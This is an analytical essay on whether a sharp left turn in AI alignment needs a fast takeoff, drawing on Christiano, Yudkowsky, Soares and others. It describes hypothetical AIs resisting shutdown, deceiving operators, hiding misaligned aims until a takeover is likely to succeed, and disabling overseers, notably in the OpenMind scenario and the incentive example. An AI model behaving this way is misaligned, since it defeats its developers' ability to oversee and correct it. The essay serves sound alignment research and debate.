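# Paul Christiano's case for gradual AI progress, and whether a sharp left turn needs a fast takeoff

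## Fast takeoff and the sharp left turn are different claims

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have argued for years about how abruptly it will arrive. Much of that argument concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. They also argue about alignment. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals and keeps to the limits that its developers intend, and the question is whether alignment could fail suddenly even if AI improves gradually. Gradual improvement would let developers practise on weaker systems before building dangerous ones, and the dispute is largely about how much that practice would help.

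Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, expects progress to be mostly gradual. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superhuman AI, expects an abrupt and probably fatal jump in capabilities. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, coined the term "sharp left turn" for the point where an AI's capabilities generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not.

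The main texts on these two claims appeared between 2018 and 2022. Christiano (2018) made the case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February. Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on that essay in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) came out late that year in a series of MIRI conversations. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, and Christiano answered it the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Soares introduced the sharp left turn in *A central AI alignment problem* on 15 June 2022. On 12 July he published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, and Christiano replied to it.

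"Takeoff speeds" is four years older than the idea of a sharp left turn, which people now often contrast it with. Christiano was writing about economic growth and about whether weaker AI systems would come before stronger ones. To work out what his essay implies for the sharp left turn, we first need to separate some claims that are often made together.

### Speed, jumps and alignment

Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A fast takeoff fails this test, typically because the decisive system arrives before weaker ones have transformed the economy. The test is based on the claim that AI progress is continuous, meaning that each very capable system follows slightly less capable ones that had nearly as much effect.

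AI progress can be both fast and continuous. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model the post discusses, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. That forecast doesn't require a jump. Although Christiano expects gradual progress, he thinks the transition from "large impact on the world" to a world transformed beyond recognition will more likely take years than decades, and he sees a real chance that it takes months.

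The growth test also doesn't measure smoothness directly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an online post about the definition, describes a world in which AI improves steadily but makes up so little of the economy that output barely responds until the technology is close to transformative. By the growth test, this would be a fast takeoff even though AI improved gradually. Although Christiano argues for gradual progress, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post.

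How capabilities grow over time doesn't determine whether alignment keeps up. That depends on generalization, which here means performing well, or behaving as intended, in situations that differ from those in training. Such a difference is called a distribution shift. An AI could in principle become much more capable suddenly and stay aligned because its goals carried over intact, or it could improve gradually and still reach a situation where it stops behaving as intended.

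Soares expects both a leap in capabilities and a failure of alignment. He thinks some team will build an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own, without specific training for its most impressive feats, and that its alignment will fail "in the same stroke". He acknowledges the gradualist objection that some larger actor, such as a government, would already have a slightly worse AI and would use it to stop any one system from taking control of the future. He answers by pointing to how abruptly humans outstripped other animals, and declines to argue the matter further. The leap is therefore the least defended part of his post. His reasons for thinking that capabilities will outrun alignment are more developed, and they mostly do not mention speed.

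### Why capabilities might outrun alignment

Developers train modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to improve its score on some task. Soares's argument starts from the observation that even tasks with little in common teach many of the same skills, such as forming accurate beliefs, planning, and noticing mistakes. He compares these skills to arithmetic. The same few laws apply to pooling apples and dividing up coins, so anyone who learns them in one case can use them in the other.

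*AGI Ruin* proposes a mechanism. A system with a false belief makes false predictions, which lower its score, so gradient descent corrects the belief. If the fault is in how the system updates its beliefs, the errors accumulate and training corrects that too. Very different training runs should then push systems toward the same place. Soares calls this place an attractor well, like a basin that balls roll into from any side. He thinks it explains how natural selection could arrive at general intelligence without foresight.

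Soares calls what a system pursues a "free parameter" of the well. Accurate beliefs and good planning are as useful for manufacturing diamonds as for curing disease, so improving them does not favor either aim. Training shapes goals to some extent, because it rewards behavior that serves the developers' purpose. But it can only do so in the situations it contains, and many different goals would produce the same behavior there. A false belief about physics will probably cause trouble somewhere in training, but a goal that matches the developers' wishes in every case they test and departs from them elsewhere would not cause such trouble.

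So far, the argument shows only that the process that improves capabilities does not help alignment. Soares also claims that this process tends to undo alignment. An AI will do better at almost any goal if it keeps running, so a capable planner has a reason to resist shutdown. Developers can train it to accept shutdown, but that habit is an exception to its general skill of finding ways to reach goals. Yudkowsky compares this to taking a system that has learned arithmetic from many problems and training it to answer, as a special case, that 222 plus 222 is 555. The false answer may survive on the problems used to teach it, but it is likely to disappear once the system works through new problems by the general rules.

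One of the first commenters on Soares's post found a gap here. Even if accurate thinking and coherent pursuit of goals, including the avoidance of shutdown, both have simple structures, an AI may not acquire them at about the same time. The commenter noted that matter and energy are equivalent at a deep level, yet people learned to harness enormous amounts of energy without learning to make matter in bulk. If AIs can do superhuman science well before they stubbornly pursue goals, developers would have powerful but still manageable systems to work with for a while. Soares's post gives reasons to expect AIs to acquire both structures eventually, but it contains little about how much time would separate them.

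A more common objection is that developers would keep training. If each adjustment makes the system a little more capable and a little closer to what its developers want, they could continue until it was capable and did what they wanted. Soares took this up in his July follow-up, in an imagined exchange with the researcher Vivek Hebbar. He replies that the objection assumes all the gains come from training. Much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks, which natural selection never had a chance to filter for reproductive success. An AI that learned by reading, experimenting or devising better methods of thought could likewise become far more capable between one gradient step and the next, with nothing adjusting its goals along the way. Soares adds that tools for reading an AI's thoughts might fail at the same point, because the AI would be inventing concepts the tools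 had never had to decode.

This reply makes the argument considerably stronger, but the argument now applies only to the extent that AI systems gain abilities by means other than their developers' training. Where the gains come from training, the imagined Hebbar's point still holds.

### Humans, fitness and contraception

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored our ancestors according to their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success at passing on their genes, including the copies carried by relatives. Apes that ate well and mated often did well by this measure. They ate and mated out of hunger and desire, because no ape could have worked out how a meal would affect its number of descendants. An observer at the time might have judged the apes well aligned with genetic fitness.

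When humans became able to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their aim. They invented condoms and went on enjoying food for its own sake, and most would object to replacing that enjoyment with a calculation about descendants. Soares notes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly anyone is eager to replace love or appetite with the explicit maximization of fitness. General intelligence improved people's beliefs without changing their motives much.

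In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky puts the rise of modern humans at about 50,000 years and observes that farming, some 40,000 years in, did not break the link between human behavior and reproduction. The link broke later, when contraception and many other new technologies arrived in a burst. Alignment of a sort therefore held through most of the growth in human capability and failed near the end. The burst was fast relative to natural selection, which needs many generations to respond, but it took lifetimes for the people living through it. On this evidence, how sudden a failure is depends on how quickly whatever controls the training can notice and correct it, and AI developers can act much faster than natural selection.

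Another early commenter on Soares's post challenged the analogy with evolution, pointing out that biologists usually define fitness relative to other members of a species, and define it differently for different purposes, so it is unclear whether evolution optimizes for anything in the way gradient descent optimizes a score. Christiano objects that developers can shape training deliberately, which makes animal breeding the better comparison. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have both traits, at least across the present range of human ability.

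Soares returned to the subject in October 2022 with *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, where he distinguished a modest claim from a strong one. The modest claim is that humans do not literally optimize for genetic fitness, but regularly trade it off against other things. The strong claim is that an AI that valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness would not produce a particularly good future. He was right to expect more argument over the strong claim. Contraception is good evidence that a long optimization process can produce a general intelligence that does not pursue what the process optimized for. But it is a single case, so it cannot show how often that happens, or whether it would happen if the people running the process were trying to prevent it.

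### OpenMind

Soares imagines how the failure might look from inside a fictional AI developer called OpenMind. Its staff train an AI in many video games and simulated worlds, and have little trouble getting it to pursue an objective they describe in English. They train it to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*, as practice for leaving the world mostly undisturbed. It learns to answer moral questions, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, as well as it answers other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy after all.

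Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it to stop convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that lesson carries over to new domains. The lesson about shutdown doesn't carry over, so the AI begins to avoid being switched off, and to deceive its operators where deception helps. OpenMind used the same training methods for both lessons, but seeing bad news clearly helps the AI pursue nearly any goal, while being switched off gets in the way.

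Soares explains in a footnote that he means intelligence general enough to be dangerous, not recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. He says recursive self-improvement is one way a sharp left turn could happen, but humans pulled far ahead of other animals without being able to understand or redesign their own brains. An argument that AI will get better at AI research only gradually therefore removes one route to the sharp left turn but doesn't rule it out.

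Two of Soares's other footnotes are about evidence, and they are the most relevant to the hope that gradual progress will teach developers what they need to know. He expects AI systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, and expects this to mislead people. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but that this gives no reason to think a smarter chimpanzee would be more likely than a smarter squirrel to give up its hunger drive for the sake of genetic fitness. OpenMind's good results are similarly weak evidence, because they come from systems that cannot yet do the things that would test their goals.

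This would matter less if developers could fail and try again. In his list, Yudkowsky stresses the "first critical try," the first time a misaligned system is capable enough that failure cannot be undone. Soares thinks alignment is about as hard as other scientific problems humanity has solved. He writes that it is trickier because we have to master general intelligence before spending much time with generally intelligent systems, but he is pessimistic mainly because he sees almost nobody working on the hard parts.

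He also saw that a theory which discounts good behavior in advance can look unfalsifiable. He said he was naming beforehand the observations that would not sway him, so that nobody could later accuse him of ignoring them. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He could not say what those thresholds were, but he hoped to recognize them. He conceded that this was inconvenient, since people who doubted him in 2022 would probably keep doubting until it was too late.

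## Christiano's case for continuity and Yudkowsky's objections

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, because worse versions of a technology are easier to build than better ones. He also argues that the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. Christiano thinks most technologies have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, and he spends much of the essay on reasons why AI might be another exception.

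Yudkowsky's most general complaint, in the commentary that opens Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), was that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then only has to show that each argument for a jump might fail. He said someone who started from the opposite default could do the same to the arguments for gradual progress. But Christiano bases his default on the argument that people compete to build useful things and pay for improvements as soon as they become worthwhile. Much of the dispute is about how far that holds for AI.

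### What the growth test measures

If output doubles in T years, it grows by an average of 2^(1/T) − 1 a year. That is about 9% for a doubling in eight years, 19% for four, 41% for two and 100% for one. In 2021 Christiano put world growth at 3–4% a year, which doubles output about every twenty years. His test for a slow takeoff requires the world economy to grow about five times that fast for four years before the first year in which it doubles.

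Christiano used "slow" to mean that AI would have larger effects on the world before superintelligence arrived, not that progress would be leisurely. In the fast scenario he contrasts with his own, annual growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky thought it disingenuous to describe the slow view as the one with earlier effects. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, so the large effects they predict may be further from today. Both descriptions can be correct, because Christiano measured time back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky measured it forward from 2021. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

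Christiano worked through an example in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human labor, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output is 100 and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, so the total had already roughly doubled, from 101 to 200. Ordinary growth in human output makes that slightly more than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

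But if AI output grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling comes earlier, when AI output goes from 33 to 167. In the four years before that, total output rises by only about a third, or by about half with ordinary human growth included. This counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grows just as smoothly.

Real economies are more complicated than this. Christiano expects humans and AI systems to be more productive together than separately, which would bring some of the growth forward. He also notes that AI research needs computers and experiments as well as labor, and that investment in AI can't keep rising at its recent pace forever. But AI systems might work mostly on AI research, speeding up progress while contributing little to the wider economy. He wrote that he had raised his estimate for a fast takeoff from 30% at the time of the essay to 40–50%. Most of the probability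 was in scenarios close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10% to the most abrupt ones. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano had since moved further toward a fast takeoff, and now put the chance of a slow one, by his own definition, at only 40%.

Yudkowsky objected to the test, arguing that growth depends on permission as well as technology. He expected world output to stay near its trend until the world ended. He argued that an AI designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely matters when regulators need years to approve it, and that cheaper construction doesn't help where building houses is illegal. Christiano replied that some places might refuse to build things, but that it would be odd for the whole world to refuse. He listed factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors as areas with room to grow. He also expects the delay between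 inventing and deploying AI systems to shrink gradually as the systems improve.

A related objection is that people could lose control of AI before any unusual change in economic output. A technology raises growth only once companies use it across much of the economy, which can take years, whereas an AI trying to take over only has to neutralize whoever could stop it. Critics of the growth test point out that Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Similarly, an AI that cost $10,000 for each hour of thought might be clever enough to escape control but too expensive to transform the economy for several years. Christiano still expects growth to come first, partly because he thinks AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies did.

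These are good objections to measuring takeoff by economic output, but they don't count against continuity. AI could improve in small steps while regulators held back growth, or while an AI gained power without selling anything.

### Would a slightly worse AI matter almost as much?

Yudkowsky's more serious objections are to the second step of Christiano's argument. He agreed that an incredibly powerful AI would have precursors, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He noted that physicists had an almost critical pile an hour before they started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful airplane weren't airplanes that flew 80% slower. And he knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

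He gave three reasons why small differences might matter so much. First, a few missing insights can make a large difference to what a system can do. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing AI technology, but it broke the trend in Go performance. Second, the world contains thresholds. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, whereas one that can hide everything has a reason to act, so two almost equally capable systems might behave quite differently. The third reason is recursive self-improvement. One AI might only help researchers build smaller systems, while the next generation could rebuild itself repeatedly.

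Christiano's claim in the debate that followed was about what systems can do. He said he had no strong view about precursors that contain 90% of a technology. He expects that earlier systems could have done practically the same thing as the first world-ending AI, perhaps more slowly. If an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, one that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and started the explosion. This answers the examples that are only about shared ideas, but not the threshold for concealment, because an AI that can act undetected gets a new option, not just a faster version of an old one.

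Christiano returned to concealment in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, arguing that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, so gradient descent would select strongly against systems that hold back. We should therefore have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive by the time one can develop molecular nanotechnology. This argument is reasonable for abilities that developers train for and measure, but it applies less to an AI that performs well on every task it is given and conceals only what it intends to do later.

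Christiano expects useful precursors because people could profit by investing in them. He argued that if a company could raise some amount of money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world. Yudkowsky replied that this argument assumes both that the developers can align the weaker system and that the stronger one gained its abilities from more of the same training, without crossing any threshold.

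They disagreed about AlphaGo for similar reasons. Christiano thought it was the kind of jump that happens when a large lab enters a field that individual programmers had led. He attributed it to more spending and said nobody would be able to repeat it in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. He said he was surprised when research produced something worth far more than it cost, and he expected this to be rare wherever competitors had already taken the easy gains.

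Yudkowsky thought that technologies often come from places where few people are looking. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone else working on transport, and other companies were investing billions in software when a small team at DeepMind built AlphaGo. He borrowed the term "secrets" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for things that people could discover but few believe exist. Yudkowsky said that in Christiano's view the path to AGI contains no such secrets, because investors know how profitable each step is and take it as soon as they can. If Yudkowsky was right that secrets remain, one group could get far ahead of everyone else, which would make progress discontinuous however one measured growth.

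Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might come from a well-funded approach that many companies were improving in small steps, and he still expected everyone to die in that case. His pessimism therefore didn't depend on AGI coming from an unexpected direction.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considered the evolution of humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but far less effect on the world. If an AI slightly worse than AGI is to AGI as a chimpanzee is to a human, it won't be very useful, and the takeoff will probably be fast.

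Christiano replied that natural selection didn't optimize chimpanzees for usefulness. An optimization process tends to improve its target measure gradually, but other properties can change abruptly. Selection favored chimpanzees that did well as chimpanzees, not those with an aptitude for science, even if science would eventually have helped their descendants. AI developers will be aiming for usefulness, so Christiano expects the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to be nothing like a real one. He thought such an AI, introduced into the world of 2018, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else.

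Yudkowsky pointed out that selection wasn't optimizing humans for science either. Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same kind of brain could later design nuclear plants. Natural selection adds relatively few genes at a time. If so few genetic changes brought so many new abilities, then some small changes to a mind make it far more general, and AI developers might find one too.

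I think in the language of possibility this is right, 

but it doesn't show that developers will find such a change before they build narrower systems with large effects. Yudkowsky partly conceded this. He agreed that progress toward generality should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it, and that gradient descent already gave systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a broad but shallow competence that no animal had. He denied that this made a smooth path the likeliest one.

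Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, attributes the human jump to culture. He argues that learning within a lifetime is far faster than natural selection, but other animals lose almost everything they learn when they die, while humans began passing some of it on. He argues that AI developers have no comparable bottleneck to remove, because they don't throw away billions of steps of learning after each small update.

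This supports Christiano's view that evolution is a poor guide, but it raises the question of why other species didn't acquire culture first. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* sets out two possibilities. Evolution may have taken an odd route and missed opportunities, in which case the beginnings of culture should have been useful to many species even without larger brains or better social skills. Or those beginnings may be of little use until a species is close to human level in other respects. In that case usefulness rises abruptly across the range of possible minds, and developers who aim for usefulness could still see a jump.

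Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about universality, the ability to keep learning until one can do almost anything. Some people expect a fast takeoff when AI crosses that threshold. Christiano argued that if universality is so valuable, designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it early, and the first universal systems will be weak. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but said it left most of the case unproven. A weak universal system might improve rapidly once its developers gave it a hundred times more computing power, and the argument doesn't guarantee four years of growth first. His reply weakens the case for the four-year test more than the case for continuity, since the system could still pass through every intermediate level as it improved. In 2022 Christiano wrote that he thought Yudkowsky's claims about speed were probably wrong and found his claims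 about hard thresholds much less plausible still.

### Chain reactions and crossovers

Recursive self-improvement is where the difference between continuous and slow matters most. Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with the physics of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each one causes. Starting from a single fission, a factor of k produces k^n fissions after n steps. Over 10,000 steps, two nearly identical factors give:

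- 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005
- 1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

The factors differ by about 0.2%, but one reaction dies out and the other grows 22,000-fold. Likewise, an AI slightly too weak to sustain its own improvement might look unremarkable, while a slightly better one might take off.

The example shows that a small, continuous change in a system can make a huge difference to what it eventually does, but not how long the difference takes to appear. If each step takes a millisecond, 10,000 steps take ten seconds, but if each takes a day, they take 27 years. A factor in between, such as 1.0001, gives only about 2.7-fold growth over the same number of steps. Whether anyone notices a system in that range depends on how quickly developers move through it. Yudkowsky thought the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement might be a month, or even an hour.

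Christiano replied by comparing AI with the human researchers it would overtake. People are already improving AI, and an AI that contributes much less than they do barely changes the rate of progress. It takes over most of the work when its contribution is about as large as theirs. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, when they take something like a year to double it. He compared this to cultural evolution, which one would expect to overtake biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

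Christiano suggested that once AI has made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, it might take another six months for the speed to double again, then three months, and so on. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, the total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. The fifth doubling would take about 11 days and the tenth less than nine hours. No real process could continue like this indefinitely, and shortages of computers or time for experiments might stop the intervals from shrinking much earlier. If every doubling instead took six months, ten of them would take five years, but progress would be continuous in both cases.

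Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the quantities this argument relies on. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano proposed tracking how much less computing power a given task requires each year, which Yudkowsky thought would be interesting but not obviously relevant. Christiano did accept that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

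Christiano restated the gradual view in 2022. He expected AI systems to improve AI by doing research much as humans do, generating ideas and finding their flaws, and to contribute a little long before they could double the pace of the field. He therefore did not think that becoming smart enough to improve itself was a crucial threshold for an AI. But he also wrote that AI could go from doing a tiny minority of the world's intellectual work to doing a large majority within a few years.

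A takeoff like the one in Christiano's example could easily fail his growth test. Once AI has doubled the speed of research, the remaining doublings fit into a single year, so any four-year doubling of world output would have to come mostly from weaker systems that companies had already deployed. If regulation or slow adoption had limited the use of those systems, the takeoff would count as fast, even though each AI was only slightly better than the one before.

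## Could alignment fail suddenly while capabilities grow gradually?

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind split the sharp left turn into three claims. The first is that an AI's capabilities generalize to many areas its developers never trained it for. The second is that the alignment methods that worked on earlier systems stop working as this happens. The third is that people fail to step in, either because they don't notice in time or because they can't find a fix.

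The researchers treated a jump in capabilities as optional. The danger is greater if the AI improves in every area at once, or in one abrupt transition, but the three claims can all be true without that. A company could watch its AI improve over several years, see its alignment methods failing, and still not find better ones. That leaves four possible combinations:

| | Alignment methods keep working | Alignment methods fail |
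|---|---|---|
| **Gradual capability gains** | Developers correct each system before building the next | A sharp left turn without a jump |
| **Abrupt capability gains** | A very powerful AI arrives with little warning but does what its developers intend | The scenario Soares expects |

A sharp left turn is therefore logically possible without a jump in capabilities, but there would have to be a reason why a small improvement undoes methods that had worked until then. The DeepMind group suggested that one missing skill might hold back many others. An AI could become steadily better at planning and research while understanding little about its own situation, and then learn how its developers train and use it. That would let it put all its other skills to better use at once. But this is an abrupt gain in capability that follows a gradual one. A better argument for sudden failure is about the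 AI's incentives, and it doesn't need an abrupt gain.

### When good behavior stops paying

Suppose an AI has aims that its developers don't share, and knows that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out. As long as it would probably lose an open conflict, its best strategy is to behave well. Say it values taking control at 100, trying and failing at 0, and continuing to cooperate at 60. It will cooperate until its chance of success passes 60%. If that chance starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a month, the AI will behave well for more than four years and then stop, though neither its abilities nor its aims changed abruptly. The developers could have learned very little from its good record, because an aligned AI would have behaved the same way.

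Christiano accepts much of this. He wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that sufficiently capable AIs with a very wide range of motivations would do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence. He also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

In Soares's original argument, by contrast, an AI stops behaving well as its understanding grows. In the incentive argument, alignment fails long before anyone can see it, and only the change in behavior is sudden. Developers have a better chance if the incentive argument is right, because the hidden aim exists for years before the AI acts on it and they might find it in that time.

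The AI also has to be patient. One that expected its developers to replace it soon might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, and a failed attempt would warn everyone. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubted that a model would develop covert aims, care only about taking over the world, and wait for a later model to do it. A commenter replied that AIs would lose little by waiting if they didn't mind which generation succeeded. The commenter added that AIs might learn to hide reliably long before they could take over. Developers could then study only the AIs that were bad at hiding, which might differ in important ways from those that were good at it.

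### What developers can learn beforehand

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the 2025 book, has an analogy that helps separate the two claims. If astronomers spotted an asteroid too late for more than one attempt to deflect it, engineers would still use what they had learned from earlier spacecraft. Earlier work helps more when the earlier problems were similar to the new one.

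Christiano sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require alignment to survive one drastic shift from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI's aims will drift, since the next round of training can correct a small error. It is a weaker answer to the worry that an AI is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, because training can't penalize something the AI hasn't yet had a reason to do.

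Christiano's comparison with animal breeding has a similar strength and weakness. A breeder, unlike natural selection, can check for the traits that matter and change the program. He thinks that if the smartest of the currently friendly humans always ran the breeding, it would plausibly break down only very far beyond current human abilities. But breeders select for what they can observe, and a capable AI, unlike a dog, might know what it is being selected for.

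Much therefore depends on whether researchers can study deception before it is dangerous. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that an AI may change its outward behavior to look aligned, which would hide other problems too. Christiano replied that researchers can study such deception in advance. He argued that solving it would let them study the other problems, while failing to solve it would kill everyone regardless of those problems.

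He was more specific in a written discussion in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. He thought researchers could almost certainly do laboratory studies of reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in how its developers score it. He gave a better than even chance that they could also study AIs that behave well only to serve later aims, if such AIs turn out to be a real problem.

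Christiano also described how researchers could persuasively demonstrate a sudden failure. They would train increasingly capable AIs in a setting where an overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats, but a smart enough AI can disable the overseer. If the AIs behave well up to some point and then disable the overseer, with no failed attempts along the way, the researchers have reproduced a sudden failure on a harmless scale. Christiano saw a difficulty with using language models for this, because they have to be smart enough to understand that they could overpower the overseer, but may instead be relying on what they have read about how closely people supervise AI.

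Christiano also thinks AIs that can double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research, and that people will find it much easier to check the results than to produce them. He concedes that this doesn't guarantee a solution, since AIs may not solve what humans couldn't.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It tests whether fixes found by AIs doing research also work in situations those AIs hadn't practised on. The new situations came from different domains or scenarios but had to involve the same mechanism, because a fix for one mechanism may not work for another. For example, a model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that lies because someone told it to. The results support Christiano on failures that people can already describe and measure, but they are much weaker evidence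 about a failure whose mechanism first appears in a dangerous system.

### Gains that don't come from training

Continued training helps only if it can keep up with the AI. In July 2022 Soares argued that an AI might learn in ways that don't involve gradient descent, and Christiano's reply mostly addressed this possibility. Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, was trying to train a "reporter" that would reveal what an AI knows, and to update it with every step of gradient descent. Soares expected the reporter to fail once the AI began to learn by other means.

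Christiano said he often thought about such cases and gave four examples. An AI might search internally for good hypotheses or plans. Patterns of thought inside it might compete, so that the ones that gain influence spread even if they serve nobody's purpose. It might reason about how to think better, or create new algorithms with their own alignment problems.

He thought some of these were real problems, but that none was likely to be fatal. Aligning an internal search is much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers can't do it directly. They have to get training to produce an aligned search, and make sure an aligned search is about as easy to learn as a misaligned one. Competition between patterns of thought may be harder to control. Developers could run a deliberate search that is more powerful than the accidental one.

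Christiano's main hope is that an aligned AI will try to stay aligned when it improves its own thinking or writes new algorithms. He argued that if humans had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to build a culture that produced more of it. An AI could try to stay aligned and fail, but it would regard this as a problem and could look for solutions as quickly as it came up with new algorithms.

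This assumes that the AI's good aims survive its own reflection, which Soares disputes. In a 2023 discussion with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Soares argued that an AI making open-ended discoveries has to think about its own thinking, and that this will lead it to reconsider what it wants.

Christiano's larger complaint was that Soares was too vague. He wanted to know what an AI would be computing after the turn, and why a particular alignment method would fail on it. Researchers usually recognize a deep problem by seeing many plausible approaches fail in the same way. But he wrote that existing alignment methods fail for more basic reasons, so nobody had examples from which to infer a sharp left turn.

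John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem may be the hard part. He thought Christiano was ignoring evidence that nobody knew how to formalize yet, like someone who says we know nothing about an updated vaccine until a large trial is complete. He also thought Christiano's approach would miss dangers nobody had foreseen. Christiano compared this objection to telling a cryptographer not to bother fixing a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard, though he admitted that this wasn't a fair summary of Wentworth's view. He said he was asking for examples, not formal definitions. Another commenter offered an example in which a language model whose parameters never change could write down ideas, test them and save the results, until the model and its notes together were much more capable than the model alone.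 A reporter trained on the original model might miss most of the knowledge in the larger system.

Steven Byrnes, who reviewed the debate in early 2025, based his version of the sharp left turn on this kind of learning. He pointed out that mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will learn more mathematics without being given new data, because they generate ideas, discard the bad ones and build on the rest. Byrnes thinks an AI that could do the same in every field would keep putting itself in situations its training never covered. He guessed that the transition would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and that people would waste the time.

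Byrnes also set out the opposing view, that alignment may generalize further than capabilities. On this view, people can have firm opinions about outcomes that nobody yet knows how to bring about, so they can teach an AI to avoid those outcomes before it can cause them. Byrnes doubts that the lesson would survive repeated changes in how the AI understands the world. He also doubts that AI can do most of the alignment work in advance, because he thinks an AI able to replace human researchers would already have made the dangerous transition. Christiano hopes that AIs can help a great deal before that transition.

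### How much time a warning would buy

Christiano was less optimistic about whether people would use what they could learn. He wrote in 2022 that there might be no "fire alarm", meaning no event that convinces nearly everyone of the danger before it is serious. Companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures wouldn't force them to solve it. No existing plan was especially likely to work without a lot of revision. He thought all this made the institutional problem vastly harder but affected the scientific one much less.

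In the discussion with Alfour, Christiano expected concern about risks to delay AI developers by three to six months if the risks looked significant but fairly subtle, and by one to two years in the middling version of the scenarios he considered dangerous. That would be a lot of extra time in a takeoff that lasted months, but perhaps not enough for researchers to find a new approach if their old one had failed.

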